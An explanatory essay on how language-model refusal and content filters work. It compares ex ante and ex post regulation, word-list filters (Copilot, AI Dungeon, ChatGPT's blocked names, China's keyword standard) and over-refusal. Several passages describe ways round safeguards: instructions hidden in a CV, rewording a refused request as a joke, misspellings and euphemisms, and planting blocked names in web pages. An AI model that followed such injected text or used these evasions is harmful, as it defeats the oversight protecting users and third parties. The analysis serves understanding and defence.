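# Refusal in language models as prevention before harm, and how jailbreaks and prompt injection get past it

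## What happens between a request and an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do coding assistants, customer-service desks and the "agents" that read email or browse the web for a user. The companies that offer these systems want them to turn down some requests, such as those for help with building a bomb, committing fraud or frightening a neighbour. Refusal means declining, for any reason, to do what a request asks. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces refusal to two sources, a tendency trained into the model itself and a separate program that detects a forbidden topic and triggers a stock reply. Such a program, which reads a request or an answer and either lets it through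 or blocks it, is called a filter.

The model's refusals and the filters sometimes fail, and some people work hard to make them fail. Most of the reasons lie in how a model ordinarily receives and produces text.

### Tokens, one after another

A model handles text in small pieces called tokens. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) explain in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a token can be a word, a phrase, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Software around the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of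 the answer.

The model gives almost all the probability to one token after "the capital of France is", but spreads it over many tokens after "Dear neighbour", so two runs on the same request can produce different letters. One run can also produce a letter and the next a refusal, because a refusal is made of tokens like any other answer.

Ji and colleagues liken the models to "improv machines" that are good at replicating patterns but have no built-in way to verify that an output is correct or harmless. The loop that generates text has no step that checks for harm, so any caution the system shows must come from the probabilities, which training can shift, or from a program outside the loop.

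### One text for the model to read

A language model receives the separate messages in a chat as a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, illustrates this with a short chat. The developer tells the chatbot to always talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A template combines both messages into one text, puts a marker before each to show who wrote it, and ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text, in this example by saying in pirate speech that helicopters are not food. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

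The pirate instruction is a system prompt: the developer's instructions, which stand before the user's text in what the model reads. Users usually don't see it and may not know it exists. (OpenAI's vocabulary differs a little here. Its "system" messages come from OpenAI, and a "developer" message holds what most people would call the system prompt.)

Results from other programs go into the same text. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the harmony format, which its gpt-oss models read, gives an example of a tool, meaning a program that the model can call. The text starts with general information about the model and the date, followed by the developer's instructions (use a friendly tone), a list of available functions, and the user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The model continues the text with a call to the weather function for that city, ending with a marker that stops generation.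 The developer's software runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as another message, and feeds the whole text back to the model, which continues from there.

Search results, web pages and emails can enter by the same route. A developer can also paste a document directly into the prompt, next to the instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a system for recruiters in which the prompt contains an instruction to score a candidate's CV against the job's requirements, followed by the CV.

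Developers try to rank the parts of a model's input by authority. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, places OpenAI's system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages (OpenAI, 2025). Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. Models learn this ranking in training and follow it only as well as they have learned it. Inside a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", with no separate channel for instructions and for data. The markers show where each message begins, but how much weight the model gives the words between them depends on training.

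### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers first pre-train the model on a huge body of text, often hundreds of terabytes and much of it from the open internet, adjusting the model until its next-token probabilities fit that text. The resulting base model continues any text in the manner of its sources, so it may well follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, here conversations in the marked format. This makes a helpful reply the likely continuation after the marker for the assistant's turn. Next, people rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the first model towards outputs that score well. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the AI developers' association Frontier Model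 Forum, pre-trained models lack built-in safety protocols. Models learn to refuse in the later stages, partly from example conversations in which the assistant declines.

### Three places to stop a threatening letter

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write an anonymous letter that will frighten his neighbour into cutting down a hedge by hinting that something could happen to the neighbour's dog. The request is malicious but minor, and the system has three chances to stop it.

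Before the model receives anything, a filter can read the man's message. If it blocks the message, the system shows him a warning or a stock refusal and the model never runs. The filter uses his words and, in some systems, the conversation so far or the user's past activity, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. No answer exists yet, so the filter has to judge harm from the wording of the request, and the two are only loosely related. A woman who wants help answering an anonymous letter she received about her own dog will use nearly all the same words as the man. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that filters built by prompting a language model tend to miss a harmful request when somebody spreads it over harmless-looking steps or several accounts. A filter that reads only the user's message also misses whatever enters later, such as a web page that a tool fetches partway through the job.

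If the message passes the filter, the model reads it with much more context than the filter had, including the system prompt, earlier messages and any documents. If the system prompt is for a service that helps crime novelists with their plots, the same letter is probably fiction. The model can also answer in part, which a filter that only passes or blocks messages cannot do. For example, it might decline to write the threat and offer a firm, lawful letter about the hedge.

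The model has only the text to go on, so it cannot check that the man is a novelist. OpenAI's Model Spec notes that an assistant running inside another company's application cannot tell whether there is an end user apart from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user does or sees. Even the conversation may be incomplete or misleading, because ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, and developers can submit messages under the assistant's label that the model never generated. Everything the model reads can also shift the probabilities of its next tokens, including words someone put there to make a refusal less likely.

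If the model writes the letter anyway, a filter on the answer can check it before the man sees it. The letter itself is better evidence than the request was. Some filters check the answer while the model is still writing it and can cut it off partway. But the letter is the same whether the man posts it or prints it in a novel, and a filter that checks only the answer lacks the request and the system prompt, which might show which he intends. Some harmful text also looks harmless, such as a polite note that mentions what time the neighbour walks the dog but makes no explicit threat.

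In a chatbot, the obvious place for this last check is between the finished letter and the screen. An agent with access to an email account is harder to check because it can send the letter through a tool call before it reports anything to the user. The Model Spec gives sending an email as an example of an action that may be difficult or impossible to reverse. Checking only the agent's answer would therefore be too late, so the check also has to cover each tool call before it runs.

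Many models also write working notes, called a "chain of thought", before the answer. OpenAI tells developers not to show users the notes from its gpt-oss models, because it did not train the notes to the same safety standards as the final answers. The notes can still be useful to a filter, as can the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. The Frontier Model Forum describes small detectors that read those numbers and may detect a problem when the request and the answer both look benign.

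All of these refusals can look the same to the user. Ji and colleagues note that screening a prompt can have much the same effect as the model's own refusal. So someone testing a product from outside may see that it refused without learning which part of it did, and testing the model without its filters measures something different from testing it with them.

### Counting the errors

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless text and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. For example, a hypothetical letter-writing service receives 1,000 requests in a day, 20 of which ask for threats. Its request filter blocks 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 harmless requests, producing 4 false negatives and 49 false positives.

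| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful requests | 16 | 4 (false negatives) |
| 980 harmless requests | 49 (false positives) | 931 |

The filter misses 20% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. Harmless requests are so much more common that they still make up 49 of the 65 blocked requests, or about three in four. Developers can make many filters stricter by lowering the threshold, the score above which a filter blocks a text. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, systems that catch more of the harm often decline more harmless requests too, a fault called over-refusal.

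Attack success rate measures the system as a whole. It is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden result. In the example of 20 harmful requests, each counts as an attempt, and 4 get past the filter on requests. If the model declines 3 of those and answers 1, and the filter on answers misses that answer, the attack success rate is 1 in 20, or 5%, although the filter on requests missed 20%. Developers stack the checks because later ones can stop attacks that earlier ones miss.

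The 5% figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. One letter from twenty requests could mean that twenty people each asked once and one of them got a letter, or that one persistent man asked twenty times until he got his. In the second case, 5% badly understates the risk to his neighbour.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection are different attacks

A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to provide what its safeguards should withhold, as when the man rewords his request until the model writes the letter. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction, as when a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV and the recruiter's system follows it.

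The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* distinguishes them by what the attacker gets around, which is the developer's instructions in prompt injection and the model's safety mechanisms in a jailbreak. They also often differ in whether the user is the attacker. The man with the hedge types his own request, so a filter on requests can read the attacker's words. The recruiter who asks for a score on a CV is the victim, and a filter that reads only the recruiter's request will find nothing wrong with it.

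## Preventing harm beforehand or answering it afterwards

Instead of refusing, the chatbot could write the letter for the man with the hedge, and the police could deal with him once he had posted it and the neighbour complained. Lawyers call stopping him in advance ex ante regulation and punishing him later ex post regulation. *Content Moderation Online* (Chiao and Harel, 2023) defines ex ante regulation as avoiding an identified harm by preventing people from causing it, which takes an option away from them. Under ex post regulation, people keep the option but face punishment if they choose badly. Criminal law is the standard example.

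Chiao and Harel write about social media, but their ideas carry over fairly well to chatbots. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argues that generative AI is the next step after search engines and social media and raises many of the same problems of control over information. Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early internal rules for moderators and later worked on AI, said in a talk that current methods of steering models have a lot in common with content moderation (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). One important difference is that a social media filter stops a person's own words from reaching other people, while a chatbot's refusal only withholds help with the words.

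### Where each safeguard falls

Social media moderation can happen before or after publication. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018), a study of how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderate content, calls moderation between upload and publication ex ante. When someone uploads a video to Facebook, this happens while the user sees a message that the video is being processed, and software almost always does it. Moderation after publication is ex post. Most of it starts with users, who at the time of the study flagged over a million items a day on Facebook for human moderators to review. Because the same software can often do both jobs, *The digital prior restraint* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) defines an upload filter by when it acts rather than by its technology.

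With a chatbot, the nearest thing to publication is the delivery of the answer to the user.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Ex ante or ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests | Before the model runs | Ex ante |
| Trained refusal | While the model writes | Ex ante |
| Filter on answers | After the model writes, before the user reads | Ex ante, if it holds back the whole answer |
| Monitoring of past conversations | After delivery | Ex post for that answer |
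| Account ban | After the company finds misuse | Ex post for that misuse, ex ante for the next |
| Prosecution | After the offence | Ex post |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training as the first line of defence against misuse, and separate classifiers that check requests and answers as standard for the most advanced models. So the leading companies already use all three safeguards that act before harm occurs.

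The filter on answers is the hard case, because it runs after the model has written the threatening letter. It still counts as ex ante if nobody has read the letter, just as it would for a video that Facebook is still processing. It no longer does if the user watches the answer appear word by word and the filter cuts it off halfway. Chiao and Harel describe a similar case on social media, where a platform removes a post after a user flags it. The removal is formally ex post but close to ex ante if it is fast enough. Cutting off an answer halfway is worse, because the chatbot's only reader has already seen part of it, while removing a post still protects everyone who has not seen it.

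Harm can also come long after the model's answer. A chatbot's insult hurts the user as soon as they read it, but if the chatbot helps someone get a weapon, the harm may come months later or never. Monitoring can therefore still prevent harm if someone reviews the conversation in time. For example, a company that finds the conversation the next day and calls the police might still prevent an attack.

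An account ban both answers harm and prevents it, since a company that bans the man for his first letter also prevents the second, at least until he opens another account. Chiao and Harel compare this kind of overlap to precedent in the courts, where a judge settles one dispute after the fact and the ruling then governs later ones. Klonick gives an example from YouTube, where copyright holders flag videos that are already public and the flagged material eventually goes into the database used to screen new uploads.

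### Reasons to act early or late

Chiao and Harel identify four factors that bear on the choice. One is fit, meaning how well a rule covers all the acts it should stop and no others. Acting early requires a rule that someone can apply before the facts are known, and such rules are hard to write. Willner told Klonick that moderators can follow an instruction to delete photos with orange hats but not one to delete photos with ugly clothes. Under Facebook's rule for credible threats, moderators removed a post if it specified any three of a time, a place, a method and a target. The letter about the hedge would not meet that threshold, because its hint that something could happen to the dog specifies only a target.

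The choice also depends on which kind of error does more harm. Chiao and Harel contrast posts that urge somebody to commit suicide, where a missed post can lead to a death and a wrong block does little harm, with governments that label their critics' speech "disinformation", where wrong blocks are the greater danger. Volume complicates the choice, because people upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute and courts could never judge it all afterwards. Chiao and Harel accept that a filter with some wrong blocks can be better than a slow complaints system that leaves most victims without a practical remedy.

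Chiao and Harel's two remaining factors favour punishing harm afterwards. Trials are public, while a company's blocking rules are mostly internal policy, and Chiao and Harel value the public argument that follows a punishment when people reasonably disagree about the rule. Norms also change, sometimes because people break them. Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat helped to discredit the rule she broke, and perfect prevention would have left no violation to argue about. They conclude that prevention suits narrowly specified, high-stakes acts governed by stable, widely shared norms.

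Society faces a related choice with accidents. It can regulate safety in advance or make whoever causes an accident pay for it, which gives people a reason to be careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) names four factors that determine which works better: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

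These were conditions for public regulation of risky activities, so they apply to a private company's refusals only by analogy. For a weapon, two of them strongly favour acting early. Nobody who kills a hundred people can pay for the harm, and an attacker who expects to die or stay anonymous has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Knowledge favours acting afterwards, since the requester knows what he wants the answer for and the company has to guess. Neither method is clearly cheaper to run, because a filter has to check every request, while courts deal only with the cases that go wrong, but each of those is expensive. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell later found that neither method reduces risk appropriately by itself, because regulators know too little and some people who cause harm never pay for it, and that using both is generally better.

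### What a refusal needs in order to prevent harm

Chiao and Harel imagine that A is about to assault B, and you can press a button that makes A lose interest, with no pain or other ill effect. It is hard to think of a reason not to press it. But they expect people to hesitate over a second button that prevents all assaults. Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, which covers comforting hugs and slaps on the back, so a button that prevented everything the law counts as assault would prevent those too. A company that trains a model to refuse to write threatening letters is like someone with the second button, because the training affects every user.

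The first button is attractive because it stops punches without ever stopping a hug by mistake, A cannot talk his way around it, and pressing it deprives nobody of anything that matters. Refusal works as prevention to the extent that it comes close to having these properties. The system must be able to recognise the harm from the request, the requester must not be able to change the decision, and the harm done by wrong blocks must be tolerable.

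Social media has one safeguard that comes fairly close. PhotoDNA, a program that Klonick describes, screens uploads for known images of child sexual abuse, of which there were around 720,000 when she wrote. It reduces each image to a numerical signature that stays recognisable after somebody alters the image. The images are illegal and the list is fixed in advance, so the software does not have to guess the user's intent. Requests to a chatbot are usually new text, so no list covers all the harmful ones, such as requests for a letter that might frighten a neighbour.

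Language models meet the middle condition least well. A censor who licensed books judged the manuscript privately, whereas a model's decision depends on the text in front of it, much of which is written by the person who wants a different decision. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for racial stereotypes and is refused, then tells the model that it is a joke and may get them. Trying again takes the user a few seconds.

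A small calculation shows how the conditions interact. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm that would follow from answering it and that nobody could repair afterwards, *r* the chance that a refusal really prevents that harm, and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless request. Refusing does more good than damage when

*r* × *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

When a system recognises harm well, *p* is high for the requests it refuses. The value of *r* is low if the requester can easily change the system's decision or find the same help elsewhere.

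### A weapon and an insult

Suppose that one in 10,000 requests on some dangerous subject comes from a person who would use the answer to build a weapon, and that a refusal stops only one such attacker in ten. Count the harm of wrongly refusing a student as 1 and the harm of an attack as 1,000,000. (All these numbers are invented.) On average, refusing a request then prevents 0.1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 10 units of harm and causes just under 1. Refusing is therefore worthwhile in this example, but it is far from sufficient protection, because nine attackers in ten still get help.

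The result depends heavily on the weight given to wrong blocks. If each one counts as 10 instead of 1, the two sides are almost equal. That could happen if the people refused include nurses who need to know how a poison acts, or engineers trying to make a plant safer. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the related point that a guardrail which stops every unsafe output could still create risk through what it excludes. Some weapon requests are also much easier to recognise than others. A stated wish to kill is evidence of intent, but a question about one ordinary step could come from a student or an attacker, and refusing all such questions would block many legitimate chemistry questions.

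Refusing to write an insult fails the test more often. Suppose a user asks for a rude message about a politician, and there is a one-in-five chance that they will do harm with it. The harm is rated 5, because the victim can reply, have the post removed or sue. If a refusal again works one time in ten, it prevents 0.1 units of harm on average, while the average loss from refusing is 0.8. Even a refusal that always worked would prevent only 1 unit, slightly more than the loss. Refusals would seldom work, though, since most people can write an insult without a chatbot.

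The harm is also hard to recognise from the words. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2019), discussing an Austrian case against Facebook, considered what would happen if the company had to block every post containing "fascist party", "lousy traitor" or "corrupt oaf". Facebook would almost certainly remove news coverage, political commentary and teasing between friends as well. A lower court had described a narrower filter that would block those phrases only next to a picture of the plaintiff. This filter would probably make fewer mistakes, but Facebook would have to run facial recognition on its users' pictures.

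Some insults are harder to undo. A long campaign of abuse against a vulnerable person can end in suicide, the case Chiao and Harel have in mind, and online posts spread quickly. Whether a harm is reversible depends on the victim and the circumstances, which a single request may not reveal.

### Restraint without a hearing

In the weapon example, 9,999 of every 10,000 people whom the system refuses have done nothing wrong. Lawyers have long worried about this under the name of prior restraint, which means stopping expression before it takes place or before a final ruling on whether it is legal. Early book-licensing laws worked this way. Vargas Penagos explains that an official approved or rejected a text, often without a hearing, and might also be blamed if an approved text caused harm. That gave the official a reason to reject anything doubtful, and a company that fears bad headlines about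 its chatbot has a similar reason. Vargas Penagos also describes the objection that prior restraint is "adjudication in the abstract," because the official has to speculate about consequences that have not happened yet.

Automating content filtering does not remove the problem of prior restraint, an objection Llansó (2020) states in the title *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*. The legal scholar Enrique Armijo argues that automated filtering before publication works much like a prior restraint, since users get no advance notice and no reasons that a layperson could understand. Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Bill Advice* (2023) reports that lawyers who examined Britain's Online Safety Bill found no requirement to tell people that a platform had blocked their content or why.

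Legal systems differ on how much prior restraint they allow. The American Convention on Human Rights prohibits prior censorship and allows only liability afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1991 that prior restraints are not forbidden as such but call for "the most careful scrutiny". A company's refusals would probably survive a challenge under United States law. Armijo argues that private moderation, automated or not, is itself protected speech, and that users have no stronger free-speech claim against automated moderation than they had against human moderation. Armijo still wants platforms to give users many of the notice and procedural rights that governments owe to speakers.

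A chatbot's refusal is a milder restraint than a blocked post, because the man can still write his letter by hand. A wrongly refused user can also usually see that something went wrong and ask again in other words. For the woman who wants help answering an anonymous letter, rewording is the nearest thing to an appeal, but the man can also use it to get round a refusal. A company that stops him from doing this takes away her appeal too, unless it offers another way to contest a decision. The restraint also becomes more severe as people depend more on a few systems. Abiri describes a public sphere that three or four global corporations dominate, and if all of them refuse the same question, trying another chatbot will not help.

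The best reply to the objection is that, for some harms, a later hearing cannot help the victim. A court can order a newspaper to pay damages for a false story, but it cannot compensate someone who has died. Chiao and Harel note that punishing people who share images of child abuse does not undo the wrong to the child. I find this reply persuasive for weapons that could kill many people.

However, Chiao and Harel quote John Stuart Mill's warning that the state's preventive function is "far more liable to be abused" than its power to punish, because almost any freedom makes some offence easier. A company could similarly describe nearly every refusal as harm prevention, and the *Playbook* warns that refusals taken to an extreme can become censorship.

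The reply supports early refusal for a short list of grave and clearly defined harms, and leaves most rude, tasteless or merely suspicious requests to later remedies. Shavell's case for using both methods applies even to the short list, because a company whose model refuses to help with weapons still has to look for the requests that got through. If the model writes insults for novelists, the company can still ban a user who sends them to a real person.

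## Filters made of fixed rules

The simplest kind of filter checks a text against tests that somebody wrote down in advance, such as a list of forbidden words or a pattern for a phone number. It learns nothing from examples. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a definition that fits this kind and most others. A developer chooses a set P of permitted texts, and the filter is a function f that takes a text x and returns

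f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is another text in P, such as "I am unable to answer". The filter passes a permitted text unchanged and replaces anything else with a refusal. The refusal has to be in P as well, or the filter would block its own reply.

The definition doesn't specify how a program checks whether x is in P. For a rule about form, such as "the text contains no slur from this list", the program only has to compare characters and can do so without error. A rule about meaning, such as "the text gives no instructions for illegal activities", is much harder to check because the same instructions can be worded in countless ways. Glukhov and colleagues call enforcing the first kind of rule syntactic censorship and enforcing the second kind semantic censorship.

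Chatbot companies mostly care about what a text means. They may object to a death threat, for example, but not to the word "kill" itself. A word list checks only which words appear, and companies use it in the hope that this will usually identify the meanings they object to. When it doesn't, the filter can apply its rule perfectly and still make the wrong decision.

### A two-word list and ten messages

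Suppose a letter-writing service blocks every message that contains "kill" or "burn". Its filter first normalises the message by changing capitals to lower case, stripping the punctuation and splitting the text into words, so that "KILL!" and "kill" count as the same word. It then checks each word against its list of blocked words. If it finds a match, it shows a stock refusal without running the model. Other services end the chat, replace the offending word or count the match towards a ban.

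| | Message | Threat? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I kill the weeds under my hedge? | No | Blocked (false positive) |
| 2 | Can I burn hedge cuttings in my garden? | No | Blocked (false positive) |
| 3 | My neighbour wrote that he will kill my dog. Who can help? | No | Blocked (false positive) |
| 4 | Can a yew hedge poison a dog? | No | Let through |
| 5 | What skills does a gardener need? | No | Let through |
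| 6 | Write a friendly note about my neighbour's hedge. | No | Let through |
| 7 | Cut the hedge or I will kill your dog. | Yes | Blocked |
| 8 | Cut the hedge or I will burn your shed. | Yes | Blocked |
| 9 | Cut the hedge or I will poison your dog. | Yes | Let through (false negative) |
| 10 | Cut the hedge, or something could happen to your dog. | Yes | Let through (false negative) |

The filter blocks three of the six harmless messages and misses two of the four threats. That makes five correct decisions out of ten, one fewer than a filter that lets everything through. (These are awkward messages, and most real requests would contain neither word.)

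Adding "poison" to the list lets the filter stop message 9, but it also blocks the sensible question about yew, which can poison dogs, so the filter still makes five errors. No extra word helps much with message 10 because it contains only common words. A list that included "happen" or "something" would block many ordinary messages.

A filter that looks for the letters "kill" anywhere in the text, instead of comparing whole words, will catch "killing" and "killer", but it will also block a question about a gardener's skills.

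### Copilot, AI Dungeon and the names that stopped ChatGPT

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, used a list of this kind in 2021. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained 1,170 words that Copilot would not respond to or include in its suggestions. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

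GitHub stored the list as hashes, which are codes that a fixed formula computes from words. Nobody can simply run the formula backwards, but people can hash many likely words and look for matches, so hashing hides the list only from casual readers. It also makes matching much more rigid than PhotoDNA's, because changing a single letter normally changes the whole code.

The list interfered with ordinary work. In a GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, programmers complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code that contained the word "gender". One of them worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic categories of data. Another pointed out that GitHub had not documented the behaviour, so users could not tell why the tool had stopped. One commenter advised disguising the word, which people with worse intentions could also do.

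AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story a player types. Its maker, the startup Latitude, first added an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players thought this improved the game's erotic writing, because the remaining suggestions used more analogies and euphemisms. In 2020 players also noticed a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect", which Latitude soon dropped.

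In 2021 OpenAI, which supplied the model for Latitude's game AI Dungeon, found that some players were generating sexual stories about children and asked Latitude to act at once. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games, or quickly build its own. It built its own, and players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, describes the filter as simple and poorly executed but doesn't give its rules. A fixed pattern that looks for a child's age would make this mistake, but a badly trained classifier could make it too.

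Automatic bans made the errors worse. Latitude admits that it wrongly banned some players, and that others lost access over text that the model had written. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes a change that Latitude announced in August 2021. If a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would handle the request and the player could carry on. According to AI Dungeon, the game later began to generate several replies to each input, so that if one fails the filter, the player can get another. This handles false positives on replies well, because the player may never notice them.

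In 2024, certain names stopped ChatGPT over a different concern, false statements about real people. Users noticed in November that the chatbot broke off with an error message when it reached the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, comparing the result to Windows' blue screen of death.

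Ars Technica attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's answers. The names caused no errors for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, so the filter was evidently part of the ChatGPT product, not the model. That would also explain why ChatGPT couldn't account for the problem. When asked about it after OpenAI had lifted the block on "David Mayer", ChatGPT replied that it could normally mention any name, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024).

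Hood was probably the first name on the list. He is an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed other people's misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented. The reasons for the other names are less clear. Zittrain had not asked for his name to be blocked, and ChatGPT gave no error for the name of Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* criticises Ars Technica for presenting speculation as knowledge, and argues that blocking names may be the cheapest answer to nuisance legal threats but is hardly sustainable or scalable.

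OpenAI needed to stop ChatGPT from saying anything false about Brian Hood, but the rule it could enforce depended on the form of the text rather than its meaning. It therefore also blocked true statements about him and any statement about another Brian Hood. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because one student was called David Mayer. Somebody could also plant a blocked name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading it. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

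The New York Times found a real David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 at 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the name as an alias, and for years the professor had his travel plans disrupted and his payments frozen. A computer that matches names cannot distinguish between two people who share one. OpenAI would not say whether the professor's case had anything to do with the block.

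### China's keyword libraries

Word lists remain in official use. China's national standard for the safety of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), services have to check what users type, using keywords, classifiers and other means, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content. If the model runs on the user's device, a keyword library or similar technology has to check its output there, and the library has to update regularly when the device is online.

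According to an appendix, an adequate keyword library should hold at least 10,000 keywords, and the company should update it at least once a week. The keywords must cover 17 of the 31 risks the standard lists. Eight of these are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion to promoting pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, so companies can choose what the other 7,500 cover.

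The appendix also sets tests for the model, using banks of questions that the company should update at least monthly.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |

With samples of 300 questions, a model can still pass if it answers 15 that it should refuse and refuses 15 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. A crude keyword list would block many harmless questions on these subjects, so the second test catches a company that passes the first by refusing anything sensitive. The main text of the standard likewise requires services to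 refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

The 90% figure applies to what the model writes before any further processing, so it is less lenient than it looks. Up to one sampled answer in ten may contain a listed risk, but the filters can still catch some of those before a user reads them.

The standard may be binding in practice, even though it is a recommendation rather than a law and its appendix is only "for reference". Bit Wise expected this in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explanation of the 2024 draft, because companies submit their keyword lists and test questions to the authorities when they apply for a licence. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells help with compliance, advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of the required 95%, since provincial regulators often demanded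 more than the draft did. However, companies run these tests themselves, and the draft did not require them to try to trick the model, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model responds when a user rewords a question. CSET also doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so hard and release new models so fast.

Trained refusal alone would not satisfy the Chinese authorities because it is too unreliable for strictly enforced controls, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies the outright blocking that Chinese services add to trained refusal.

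### Why word lists are brittle

A list of banned words contains only the wordings that somebody thought of. AI Dungeon's safe mode removed certain words, and the same scenes came back in euphemisms. Misspelling is even easier. Glukhov and colleagues note that a misspelled word gets past a simple filter and often keeps its harmful meaning. Language models make this worse because they learned from untidy internet text and usually understand misspelled words.

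Better normalisation helps up to a point. The program can treat accented letters as plain ones, or delete spaces and hyphens to find a word that somebody has broken up. But each of these steps also causes false matches in some harmless texts. For example, deleting the spaces and hyphens from "a task ill-suited to beginners" produces a string that contains "kill".

Other languages cause both missed threats and false alarms. An English list misses a threat written in German, and if the developer adds the German word for poison, "Gift", the filter will block English requests for birthday gift ideas. The capital letter would have helped distinguish the two words, but normalisation removed it. China's standard requires the question banks to cover every language that a service supports, but does not require this of the keyword library.

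Most of the false positives, such as the quoted threat in message 3, come from missing context. A developer can capture a little context with longer patterns. For instance, blocking "kill your" instead of "kill" would release messages 1 and 3 and still stop message 7. But it would also block a warning that frost will kill your seedlings, and miss a threat to kill "that dog of yours". More exceptions can fix these cases, but each exception is another rule about form, with its own errors. A text in code can even satisfy every such rule, which matters for the proofs that filters of meaning cannot be complete.

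Lists also go out of date as new slang, names and events appear, which is presumably why the Chinese standard calls for weekly updates. A wrong block may also stay in place until somebody notices it and complains loudly enough. OpenAI removed "David Mayer" within about a week of the first Reddit posts about it, but Brian Hood's name, which had been stopping ChatGPT since at least mid-2023, was still on the list at that point.

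### What fixed rules do well

Word lists still have advantages, one of which is that they need only a tiny fraction of the computing that a language model needs to write a reply. With a suitable index, the program does about one lookup for each word of the text, whether the list has two entries or 10,000.

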